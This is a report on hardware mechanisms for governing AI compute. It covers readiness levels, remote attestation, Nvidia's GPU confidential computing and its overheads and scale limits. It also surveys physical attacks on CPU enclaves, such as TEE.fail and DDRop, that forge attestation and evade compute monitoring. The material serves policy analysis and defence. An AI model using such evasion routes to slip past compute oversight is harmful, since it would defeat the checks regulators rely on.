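# Hardware mechanisms for constraining AI systems and the readiness of the trusted hardware they need

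## Readiness levels, trusted hardware and what it could constrain

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in or attached to a computer chip that report, verify or restrict how people use the chip. Most proposals concern AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models, chiefly data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Since about 2023, researchers have suggested using such features to enforce rules on AI development. For example, a chip might report how much computation it has performed, prove which software it loaded or slow down when its licence lapses. Current products include some of the necessary parts, but others are still only proposals.

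One reason to constrain AI through hardware is that a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold, whereas people can easily copy data and algorithms, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Few companies make advanced chips. Nvidia dominates design, TSMC of Taiwan dominates manufacture, and ASML and a handful of others supply the factory equipment. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them could leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

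The engineering has had less scrutiny than the policy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) criticizes policy papers for invoking on-chip metering and kill switches without assessing whether they can be built, at what cost, by when, and which attackers they could withstand. Answering these questions first requires a common measure of how finished a technology is.

### The readiness scale

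The usual measure of readiness is the technology readiness level (TRL), a number from 1 to 9. NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version, which had seven levels, in 1974. NASA moved to nine in the 1990s, and industry and other government bodies adopted the scale with small changes. The *TRA Guide*, a 2020 handbook from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), includes the Defense Department's definitions, which are summarised below.

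| TRL | Stage | What must exist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Paper studies of a technology's basic properties |
| 2 | Concept | A proposed use, possibly speculative, with analysis only |
| 3 | Proof of concept | Laboratory tests of separate components |
| 4 | Components together in a laboratory | A rough assembly that works |
| 5 | Components in a relevant environment | A more faithful assembly with realistic supporting parts, in simulated conditions |
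| 6 | Prototype in a relevant environment | A representative prototype, in a high-fidelity laboratory or simulated operation |
| 7 | Prototype in an operational environment | A prototype at or near the planned system, in real conditions |
| 8 | Finished system | The final form, with successful tests under expected conditions |
| 9 | System in service | The final form, with a record of successful operation |

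A counter that records how many operations an accelerator performs would let a regulator check whether a training run has crossed a legal threshold. The counter reaches TRL 3 when laboratory tests confirm predictions about its separate parts, such as the counting circuit. At TRL 4, that circuit works on a bench in a crude assembly with the memory that stores the total and the unit that signs it. TRL 6 requires a representative prototype that runs in conditions close to real ones. TRL 7 requires a prototype that is near its final design and works in an actual data centre. The counter reaches TRL 9 only when the finished product has worked in normal service.

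According to GAO, product development usually starts once a technology reaches at least TRL 6, and preferably TRL 7. A TRL measures only the technology's maturity, not whether a project will meet its budget or deadline.

A system's TRL depends heavily on how "relevant" and "operational" are interpreted. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to the agency's systems engineering handbook, says that an environment relevant to one application may be irrelevant to another, and that assigning a level takes judgement. If a "heritage" system, meaning one with a good record in some earlier use, has a new architecture and a new environment, its level drops to TRL 5, at least initially. Further analysis may raise it to 6 or 7 if the old and new are similar enough, but the old TRL 9 no longer applies. NASA also rates a whole system by its least mature element, so a system with one part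 at TRL 2 is itself at TRL 2. Even a set of mature parts gets a lower rating as a unit if nobody has yet put them together.

These rules matter for AI chips because many proposals reuse parts from other security products. Cloud companies, for example, use protected zones inside processors to run customers' software without seeing the customers' data. O'Gara and colleagues observe that the physical security of these zones does not address an untrusted operator or a machine that nobody inspects. An owner who has physical access to the chip and wants to defeat its protection creates a new environment in NASA's sense. On that reasoning, a feature with years of commercial service would start again at about TRL 5 when a regulator wants to use it against the owner.

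Published ratings do not always follow the official definitions. Ansari sorts twenty mechanisms into four bands. The highest, "currently deployable", corresponds to TRL 7 to 9 and includes any mechanism with a functional prototype. Under the Defense Department's definitions, a prototype reaches TRL 7 only after it has been demonstrated in real operating conditions.

### How a chip proves what it is running

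Trusted hardware depends on digital signatures. A device or a company keeps one key private and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that a message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it since.

A chip's root of trust is the component that its other security claims depend on, and it usually holds a key fixed at manufacture. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published in January 2023 in the RFC Editor's series of internet technical specifications, uses the term for components that someone has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. Each check on a chip relies on an earlier one, and the first relies only on the manufacturer's word.

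In secure boot, the chip uses its root of trust to check the signature on its firmware, the lowest layer of software, before running it. If the check fails, the chip does not start. A chip can also measure software, which normally means computing a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The RFC Editor gives the example of a device whose read-only code measures the bootloader, which then measures the core of the operating system before starting it. Unlike secure boot, which blocks unapproved software, measurement only records what loaded, and someone else must judge whether it is acceptable.

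A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor that protects code and data even from the machine's operator. According to RAND's guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, TEEs encrypt data before storing them in memory and decrypt them only when needed for a computation. The protection should hold even if an attacker controls the operating system. Running workloads in a TEE is called confidential computing, and it protects data in use as well as the data in storage or on a network that ordinary encryption covers.

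A distant customer still needs some way to establish that the TEE is real and contains the right program. Remote attestation provides it, in the form of a signed report from the chip about its identity and its software. Suppose a company will send its AI model to a rented server only if the server runs approved software. In the RFC Editor's terms the server is the attester and the company is the relying party. A verifier, which may be the company itself or a separate service, examines the report. One exchange goes like this:

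1. The verifier sends a challenge, a random number (or nonce) that nobody could have predicted.
2. An isolated part of the server's chip collects measurements of the software that has loaded, and of any settings that affect security.
3. The same part signs the measurements and the nonce together, using a private key that the server's operator should have no means of reading.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, relying on the manufacturer's assurance that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It then compares the measurements with reference values, which are the known-good fingerprints and usually come from a manufacturer.
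5. The company receives the result, applies its own policy and decides whether to release the model. Its default is to distrust the server until a satisfactory result arrives.

The nonce stops an operator from passing off an old report as a new one, but it shows only that the signature is recent. The chip may have taken the measurements hours earlier, when it started, and its state can change just after it signs. A match with the reference values shows only that the chip loaded a known program. Someone still has to examine that program to find out whether it does what its makers promise. O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue that if a module that holds keys and signs data receives corrupt input, nobody can trust its output, even if the module handled the input correctly.

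Everything else depends on keeping the signing key secret. Anyone who compromises the attesting part of the chip, or the factory process that installs its key, can forge evidence. The RFC Editor describes degrees of protection ranging from ordinary separation between programs, through TEEs, to specialised hardware with defences against physical attack. A person holding a device can attack it in more ways, so a verifier might trust devices on its own premises but distrust identical ones in other people's hands. Proposals for governing AI mostly face the harder case, because the party whose conduct is in question holds the chips.

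Scale adds another difficulty, because developers train the most capable models on many thousands of chips at once. The attestation architecture allows for composite devices, in which a lead component gathers evidence from the others and passes it on. But O'Gara and colleagues say joint reporting by many chips still needs research, since an auditor may learn little from one chip's trustworthy report about whether the whole cluster is breaking a rule.

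### Conditions on use, and why they are not goals

With these parts, a chip can support several kinds of condition. The simplest is a condition on which code runs. Secure boot keeps out unapproved firmware, and attestation reports what loaded. A second is a condition on the amount of computation. Accelerators already have performance counters for arithmetic, memory traffic and data passing between chips, but engineers built them for debugging, and O'Gara and colleagues note that the user can reset them. A regulator would need meters that the user can't control and that keep their totals when power is lost. A chip can also support conditions on its location, because a signed reply takes time to travel to a distant server and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Finally, a chip can withhold some or all of its performance unless it holds a licence with an authorised signature.

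Someone has to control that signature, and people may not trust whoever does. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which had a built-in way for government agencies to access people's voice messages once they had established their authority. The chip was not widely adopted because people worried about privacy and about weaknesses that could cause leaks. O'Gara and colleagues expect similar suspicion of any scheme for monitoring AI chips.

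Some mechanisms could provide more detail about what a chip is doing. Ansari reports that software classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on operators who disguise their workloads. A TEE might also certify that a model was not trained on a particular dataset, or that it received a particular score on a particular safety test.

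None of these mechanisms can detect or constrain a model's goals. Two models of the same size could be trained in the same data centre with the same approved software, the same amount of computation and valid licences, yet one might refuse to help a user plan a cyberattack while the other helps. The readings for code, computation, location and permission could be identical for both. The models differ in their billions of numerical weights, and an accelerator multiplies those numbers without testing what behaviour they make likely. A chip could check that the weights match a file that some authority has approved, but the approval would be only as good as the authority's evaluation of the model. The hardware would only add assurance that nobody had swapped the file.

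"Alignment" in AI research usually means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend. Applied to chips, it can only mean that someone enforces conditions from outside the model. This is useful because a working cap on computation holds whatever the model's goals are, however badly its developers have misjudged them. But the conditions do not stop a dangerous model that complies with all of them.

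So every condition needs a separate argument to connect it with good behaviour, and that argument can fail even when the hardware works perfectly. The most common argument is that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. The EU's AI Act follows this logic when it presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. Ansari gathers objections to this argument, which would apply even if the hardware measured computation perfectly. Hooker, a critic of such thresholds, calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". A developer can train a large model, never release it, and use its outputs to train another model that falls below the threshold. Extra computation at the time of use can also make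 a model more capable, and a limit on training does not count it.

### Attackers, and how much resistance is enough

A threat model describes the attackers a system must withstand and the access they have. Ansari thinks writers on AI governance too often treat "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property, and divides the likely attackers into three tiers.

Commercial actors want to save on licences or escape reporting duties. They mainly use software attacks, such as exploiting weak firmware checks or errors in the licensing logic, or disguising their workloads. Ansari considers these attacks manageable in principle with roots of trust, signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot, which high-end accelerators already have in some form.

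Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions can also physically attack selected chips. With commercially available equipment, they could extract secret keys from small, lightly protected circuits or cause a licence check to give the wrong answer. Smartcards and payment terminals have defences against this, but these defences need extra chip area, power and design effort, which Ansari thinks some of the AI proposals do not account for.

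States have laboratories that can take a chip apart, reverse-engineer it and alter its circuits. Ansari finds it implausible that even a state would do this to thousands of chips one at a time. The more serious danger from states is a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacture that affects a whole production run. All three tiers consist of human organisations, which fits most proposals because they aim to make chip owners follow a rule and affect the models only through those owners.

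Ansari derives a standard from these tiers that falls well short of perfect resistance. For companies and non-state groups, getting round the mechanism should cost more than complying. For states, an attack should leave traces that inspectors can find later by examining chips, cutting samples open or noticing gaps in a registry. Ansari compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors cannot physically stop a government from diverting nuclear material but have a good chance of finding out. The idea goes back to work by Aarne and colleagues. O'Gara and colleagues call such hardware tamper-evident, meaning that an inspector can notice interference quickly and cheaply, though the hardware does not prevent it. Tamper-resistant hardware puts an attack beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers, and tamper-proof hardware puts it beyond the capabilities and budgets of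 all of them.

The tamper-evident standard suits a treaty between governments that fear exposure, but it is weaker elsewhere. O'Gara and colleagues, also drawing on Aarne, distinguish adversaries who are very averse to being caught, those who will spend heavily but still want to hide, and those who are indifferent to being caught. Evidence of tampering does not deter the last group. An inspector must also examine the chip to find the evidence, and a smuggler is unlikely to grant that access. The evidence may also turn up only after a forbidden training run has finished.

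The argument that physical attacks do not scale has exceptions too. Where a rule limits how many chips may work together, O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could link clusters meant to stay separate, at far less cost than attacking every chip. They add that as chips grow more complex, it becomes harder for attackers to find the circuit they want and for defenders to find a hidden backdoor. This is a problem for a standard built on evidence, since the state attack that worries Ansari most may also be the hardest to detect. The tools are also getting cheaper, so smaller groups may become able to use techniques that now need a state laboratory. The short working life of accelerators, which O'Gara and colleagues put at around three years, offsets this a little.

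O'Gara and colleagues ask for more than Ansari does. They think anti-tamper measures may need to be unusually reliable because covert evasion could bring large economic or military gains. Much of the disagreement depends on how much harm a single undetected violation could do. Detection and penalties might be enough if the harm would come from many violations over time, but if one secret training run could be catastrophic, proof of it a year later is of little use.

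A mechanism's readiness level also depends on which attackers it must withstand. If the mechanism is meant to constrain its own user, its operational environment includes hostile users, and a demonstration in a cooperative data centre does not test it against them. A prototype that has withstood attacks by a company's programmers may rate TRL 7 for domestic regulation but much lower for a treaty between rival states.

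## Confidential computing on AI chips

Nvidia already sells AI accelerators with a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets a chip prove which software it started with and hide its work from whoever runs the machine. Nvidia offered early access on the H100 chip in July 2023, made the feature generally available in February 2024, and has since extended it to the next two generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Proposals for governing AI often start with this feature because it puts a root of trust, secure boot and remote attestation on the accelerator itself. Ansari considers it the most relevant TEE for AI governance for the same reason.

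### From the processor to the GPU

A GPU can't form a complete TEE on its own, according to Intel's documentation for its attestation service (Intel, 2026). The server's central processor (CPU) sends the GPU its instructions and data, so the protection has to start at the CPU. The CPU needs a feature such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which isolates a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Cloud companies rent out virtual machines and control them through a program called a hypervisor. With TDX or SEV-SNP on, the hypervisor can still shut the virtual machine down but can't read the machine's memory.

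Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how the protected zone grows to include a GPU:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a private signing key into the GPU.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks that Nvidia signed its firmware. The hardware then blocks any change to the firmware until the next reset.
3. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the protected virtual machine, agrees on a secret key with the GPU's firmware. From then on they encrypt the data that passes between them.
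4. The GPU signs a report on its identity, firmware and settings, and the customer has a verifier check it.
5. If the report passes, the customer can release secrets to the machine, such as the key that decrypts an AI model, and programs can run.
6. At the end, the system wipes the GPU's state and destroys the session keys.

Outside devices, including the GPU, can't access the virtual machine's memory, so the encrypted link in step 3 goes through a shared area called a bounce buffer. The driver encrypts the data and puts them in the buffer. The GPU copies them from there and decrypts them inside a protected region of its own memory. Each message carries a tag that reveals any alteration, and both sides count messages so that an attacker can't record one and send it again later.

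For step 4, Nvidia runs a Remote Attestation Service that compares the GPU's measurements with reference values for each version of the firmware and driver. Nvidia describes attestation as proof that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. Because the GPU depends on the CPU, Intel recommends checking both together. Intel's service verifies the CPU's evidence itself, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia and combines the results. In Intel's sample output, each GPU's entry lists the hardware model, an identifier, the software versions, and whether secure boot was on and debugging was off. The output has no field for which AI model the GPU trained or how many operations it performed.

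### What the protection costs

Encryption hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic, but it does slow traffic into and out of the chip, so jobs that communicate more slow down more. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work at the company Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, with protection on and off. They tested only the system's speed and assumed it was secure. They trace the slowdown to two sources.

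The first is the handover of work from the CPU to the GPU. Each handover took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each step can need many handovers. Asad and Grunseid calculated that the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B needed about 185 per step when running on the serving program vLLM. The extra time for these handovers added roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5, and throughput fell by a third. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording a whole step as a single job, which the CPU hands over once. In a synthetic test, that reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

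The second source is traffic between GPUs. B200 chips encrypt what they send each other over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, and this takes away about 11% to 18% of the connection's speed. Software can't remove this cost, although dividing the work differently among the chips can reduce the traffic. The main results were:

| Job | B200 chips | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Serving Qwen3-8B with standard software | 1 | 34–39% lower throughput |
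| Serving Qwen2.5-72B with patched software | 1 | Typically about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 8 | About 3% |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | About 14% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model | 8 | Steps 13% longer |
| Training the same model with 8-bit numbers | 8 | Steps 24% longer |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter model that uses only part of its network at a time | 8 | Steps 11% longer |

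With the standard software, the GPU sat idle after every token while the CPU copied that token back. The patches move the copying into the background. Training is harder to fix because the chips must keep combining their results over the encrypted connection.

The worse results for the older H100 come from a harder test. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested a single H100 that repeatedly swapped language models in and out of its memory. Throughput was 45–70% higher without protection, so protection reduced it by 31–41%. Each swap sends an entire model through the slow encrypted link from the CPU, whereas a server that keeps one model loaded sends very little data over it.

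Nvidia's own figures are close to the better results in the table. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, a 2026 Nvidia blog post, advertises 98% of normal performance. In its test of the 397-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-397B on a server with B300 chips, a later Blackwell design, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, and only two of the fourteen settings reached the advertised 98%.

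Whether developers would accept this overhead depends on why they are taking it on. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, roughly guess that a governance feature becomes a significant burden when it adds overhead of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require the feature and 20% if it has high-level support. By that measure, the overhead for well-tuned serving is already acceptable. Training, the activity that compute thresholds are meant to catch, has an overhead of 11–13%, more than double the 5% figure for features required by regulation.

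### How many chips it can cover

GPU confidential computing can cover several GPUs at once, according to Intel's and Nvidia's documentation. Nertney and Mandakolathur described an eight-GPU mode for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, in August 2025. Intel's documentation, dated June 2026, lists multi-GPU attestation for the H100 and the B200, for up to eight GPUs per request. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that multi-GPU use was not yet supported, repeating a 2025 statement by Petrie and colleagues that was out of date by then.

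| Generation | GPUs in one protected environment | Connection between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 1, or all 8 in a server | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Up to 8 in a server | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 in a rack | Encrypted |

On Hopper, the eight-GPU mode works only in one type of air-cooled server, and anyone who can tap the connection between the GPUs can read the traffic. Blackwell encrypts this traffic, but support arrived later than the August 2025 white paper suggests. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reported that the connection between eight GPUs did not appear in protected mode. The user was told that a later release would add encrypted NVLink for the B200, and eventually confirmed that eight-GPU systems worked with version 590 of the driver.

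NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its Confidential Containers software now list the B200 for use with one or several GPUs, but every GPU on a server must be in protected mode, and a multi-GPU job requires assigning all of them to a single virtual machine.

Vera Rubin raises the maximum size of a single TEE to a rack. Nvidia describes the NVL72 system as one TEE that spans 72 GPUs, their CPUs and their connections, and promises "near-native performance". Asad and Grunseid's measurements cover only Blackwell, so they don't test this promise. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* that shipments were starting in the summer of 2026.

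A rack is still small compared with a training cluster. Nvidia's standard building block for Vera Rubin data centres combines eight racks, or 576 GPUs, and the company expects customers to join these blocks into clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs. Nvidia and a company called Noetra are planning one site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, equivalent to about 382 racks, each with its own protected environment.

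Moving data between protected servers is also slow, at least on Blackwell. In an ordinary cluster, a network card can read a GPU's memory directly and send the contents to a GPU in another server. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks this, so data must go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the second GPU. The encrypted path between a CPU and a GPU carried at best about 10 gigabytes a second, compared with more than 50 without protection. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this would slow a job spread over several servers.

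A newer standard called TDISP could remove the detour by letting the GPU and the network card exchange data directly inside the protected zone. Hardware and driver support for it was not yet shipping on the system Asad and Grunseid tested. Vera Rubin uses TDISP within the rack, and its network cards can encrypt traffic that leaves the rack.

Fast encrypted networking would not solve the problem of joint reporting that O'Gara and colleagues raise. If the 27,500 GPUs were in eight-GPU servers of the kind Intel's service supports, checking them all would take about 3,400 requests, which computers can easily handle. But each result covers only its own server. A developer could submit good reports from 3,000 servers and leave out another 400 that worked on the same model, and the reports would not reveal the omission.

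Ansari argued that TEEs were better suited to small, bounded checks on a single GPU than to proving claims about a whole frontier training run. That mostly still holds, although the bounded checks can now involve eight GPUs, or 72 on the newest systems. This is enough to serve many large models, but not to cover the largest training runs.

Nvidia seems to be ahead of other accelerator makers at this scale. The news site VentureBeat called the NVL72 the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and their connections. Intel and AMD both make AI accelerators, but in the systems described here they supply the CPU's TEE. TDISP is an industry standard that covers other devices as well as GPUs, so a rival accelerator could join a CPU's protected zone in much the same way.

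### What a governance use would still need

Nvidia built Confidential Computing to protect a cloud customer from the company that runs the servers. Its stated goals are to stop the host machine from reading or altering the customer's code and data. But a rule about AI development has to bind the developer, who may be that customer or may own the servers.

If a law required developers to declare large training runs, cloud companies could report undeclared runs on the GPUs they rent out, but Confidential Computing could make those runs harder to notice. It hides the developer's program and data from the cloud company and restricts the management tools that technicians use to inspect a GPU, leaving only basic information about the card's health. The cloud company would still know how many chips the developer rented and how much power they drew. The software classifiers that Ansari describes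 also use finer signals, such as memory traffic, which Confidential Computing could make harder to collect.

A developer that owns the servers can leave Confidential Computing off, since it is a setting that the machine's owner turns on. A customer can refuse to send its data to an unprotected machine, but a regulator has no such leverage unless the chip needs something the regulator controls, such as a licence.

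Confidential computing can already restrict a machine's owner in one situation, where a company licenses its AI model to a client and may want to run it on the client's servers without letting the client copy the weights. Nvidia's *Release Notes* list protecting models on untrusted infrastructure as a purpose of its container software. The model's owner can withhold the decryption key until attestation succeeds, which lets it set conditions on the model's use. The client can still train or run any other model on the same chips.

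Trustworthy counts of computation are also missing. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that full confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters because an attacker could use the counts to infer what a customer is doing. Nvidia offers a separate developer mode that keeps the encryption and turns the counters back on, but it is meant for engineers tuning their own programs. A regulator would need accurate, signed counts that reveal little else about the work.

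Wiping the GPU's state after each session properly protects a customer's secrets, but it makes it harder to keep the lasting tally needed to limit total computation. Rules that depend on dates or durations also require accurate timekeeping, according to Petrie and Aarne. Nvidia's blog post says that attestation usually happens once, at start-up, so by itself it shows how a job began but provides little evidence of how long it ran.

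Running the checking software on the CPU would avoid the need for the missing counters. Petrie and Aarne call this the most straightforward option for outside developers, because a TEE can prove which program the CPU is running. Without any change to the GPU, the program could record how a model was trained, but only for work that the owner chooses to let it monitor.

A separate device that inspects the GPU's memory would give a more independent view. Nvidia already lets other companies' hardware read that memory directly in ordinary mode, but confidential mode blocks such access, as Petrie and Aarne note. They think Nvidia may have to relax the block anyway so that protected jobs can run efficiently across several servers. Access for inspectors would need careful limits, because customers use confidential mode to keep outsiders from reading their data.

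The checks also depend heavily on Nvidia, which installs the key, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the attestation service. Intel lets customers verify GPU evidence locally, but they still need Nvidia to supply the reference values and confirm that a chip's certificate is still valid. Businesses that buy Nvidia's chips have already decided to trust the company, but a government relying on a treaty with the United States may be less willing to trust an American manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne therefore ask for an open-source design that outsiders can audit for backdoors.

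Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against basic physical attacks, such as a device that listens in on the connection between the CPU and the GPU, but treat sophisticated ones as out of scope. That is enough for a customer of a guarded data centre, but not for a regulator whose adversary owns the chip. Ansari therefore rates attestation tied to a licence at TRL 4 to 6 if it builds on the existing commercial technology, but only TRL 2 to 3 if it must resist a state with physical access. The lower rating looks right, since physical attacks on CPUs have already undermined GPU attestation.

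## Processor enclaves and security modules under physical attack

Nvidia's Confidential Computing depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE) inside the server's CPU, often called a processor enclave. Banks protect their cryptographic keys with hardware security modules (HSMs), sealed devices that erase their secrets when someone breaks in. Intel and AMD design enclaves for machines in buildings that attackers can't enter, while the makers of the strongest HSMs assume that an attacker may carry the device away. Hardware that enforces rules on the owner of an AI chip has to withstand the same kind of attack as those HSMs, because the owner has physical access to the chip. The protection on today's AI servers still depends on keeping attackers out of the building.

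### What enclaves promise about memory

Intel's SGX, which reached the market in 2015, isolates part of a program, while TDX and SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine. In all three, the processor holds the encryption keys, but most of the encrypted data sit in separate memory modules on the same circuit board.

A memory system can offer three guarantees. Confidentiality means that outsiders can't read the data. Integrity means that the processor detects if someone alters the data. Freshness means that it detects if someone replaces the data with an older version that was valid when the processor wrote it. Without freshness, a program that keeps a running total of a developer's computation could read last week's lower total, correctly encrypted, and treat it as current.

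Enclaves lost some of this protection when they moved from PCs to servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel wanted to raise the amount of memory SGX could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The server designs dropped the integrity guarantee and the defence against replayed old data. They also encrypt deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produce the same encrypted result, which can reveal patterns. Chuang and colleagues consider deterministic encryption one of the fundamental problems with server TEEs, and say that combining the older guarantees with large memories needs more research.

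### Software flaws and their fixes

Researchers have often broken enclaves without touching the hardware. Foreshadow, published in 2018, extracted the keys that SGX processors use to sign attestation reports. Intel responded with new microcode, the lowest layer of instructions inside a processor. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists several later breaks, including Downfall against SGX in 2023, and TDXdown and Heckler against TDX in 2024. CacheWarp, published in 2023, was the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection.

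Vendors usually fix vulnerabilities with an update, and customers can use attestation to require it. In 2025 AMD disclosed that its processors did not properly check the signatures on microcode, so a machine's administrator could load a malicious version and expose a protected virtual machine. AMD released a fix, and a customer can confirm from the attestation report that a server has it.

Updates can take months, however. ETH Zurich researchers told AMD in August 2025 about Fabricked, a flaw that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware, AMD published its guidance in April 2026, with patches for three generations of server processors. Two more attacks on SEV-SNP, called Mior and Skyfall, followed that summer. The Hacker News reported that AMD's first fixes were dated August 12, but that it planned to send the firmware for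 complete systems to server makers only in November and December. A cloud customer can move its work elsewhere while it waits for a fix, but a regulator would have to either halt lawful work on every affected chip or accept reports from hardware with a published flaw.

Programmers also have to handle some weaknesses themselves. Researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German institute CISPA and Google found that a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data from virtual machines under TDX. In response, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) states that software inside the TEE can prevent this if its developers follow Intel's guidelines on such leaks.

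In *Breaking the Root of Trust*, which covers 2023 to 2025, Intel reports that outsiders found ten hardware vulnerabilities in AMD's newest platforms and none of the same kind in its own. The comparison leaves out side channels, which leak information through clues such as timing. Intel's count of zero also can't include physical attacks like those of 2025, which extracted attestation keys from recent, fully updated Intel processors.

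### Physical attacks since 2025

BadRAM, an attack from 2024, showed that tampering with memory could undermine SEV-SNP. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists firmware updates for third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors and recommends physical security precautions. Later attacks have been harder to fix because they exploit the design of the memory encryption. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are two generations of server memory, and current servers use DDR5.

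| Attack | Year | Guarantee that failed | Reported equipment cost | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Confidentiality and integrity | Under €50 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 |
| WireTap | 2025 | Confidentiality, including attestation keys | Up to $1,000 | SGX with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Confidentiality, including attestation keys on Intel | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5, and Nvidia attestation that relies on the CPU |
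| DDRop | 2026 | Freshness, and through it the integrity of TDX and its reports | $159 in parts | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 |

Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. The university says that someone with access to a server's motherboard, such as a maintenance worker, can carry out the attack without leaving a trace. WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the hardware cost of the two attacks at $50 to $1,000.

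Neither chipmaker treated the results as defects. Intel (2025) said both attacks were outside the protection its memory encryption offers and it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) acknowledged a possible loss of confidentiality and integrity, but said AMD planned no fix because the attack was outside SEV-SNP's published threat model. The researchers told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update could fix the weakness Battering RAM exploits.

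Intel pointed to an optional integrity mode in its newer Xeon processors, which gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The TEE.fail attack soon showed the limits of that advice by breaking confidentiality, which checks for altered data do not protect. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the same newer processors as affected, and Intel again called the attack out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also announced no fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel believes new microcode can't change the encryption on existing chips, and they expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

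TEE.fail matters most for AI because it extended to GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose status was fully up to date, which let them produce valid-looking reports for a machine with no protection. They then ran GPU workloads outside any TEE while passing Nvidia's attestation, and presented a report from a GPU in another computer as their own. They did not need to break into a GPU or read its memory. A genuine GPU report is therefore not reliable evidence about the machine that presents it.

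A stolen key also weakens the argument that physical attacks do not scale. An attacker who extracts a key from one processor can sign false reports for other machines without opening them. The verifier can limit the damage by accepting only processors on a list, or by rejecting the stolen key once it learns of the theft.

DDRop, an attack that researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed in September 2026, forges attestation reports without stealing a key. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) showed in *DDRop* that an attacker on a TDX machine could start a virtual machine containing any software and have the processor certify it as an approved one, even in Intel's stronger integrity mode. In the default mode, the attacker could also read another customer's protected data without changing that customer's attestation status. According to The Hacker News'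 *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, as earlier attacks had only read data from it.

De Meulemeester and colleagues told Intel and AMD about DDRop before publishing it. Intel had already said publicly in October 2025 that its memory encryption does not protect against altered or replayed data when the attacker has physical access, and it traced that position to a 2021 paper.

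AMD has made at least one exception by providing fixes for an attack that needs physical access and falls outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes the attack and the fixes, which AMD provided as an extra layer of defence. The weakness was in firmware, which AMD can replace on chips already in use.

### Why the owner is the hard case

The makers' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer. Large cloud companies guard their buildings, check their staff and would lose a lot of business if they attacked their customers. DDRop also requires control of the server's start-up software and its operating system or hypervisor. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that TEE.fail requires control of the operating system's kernel. An intruder would have trouble getting both that control and time alone with the machine.

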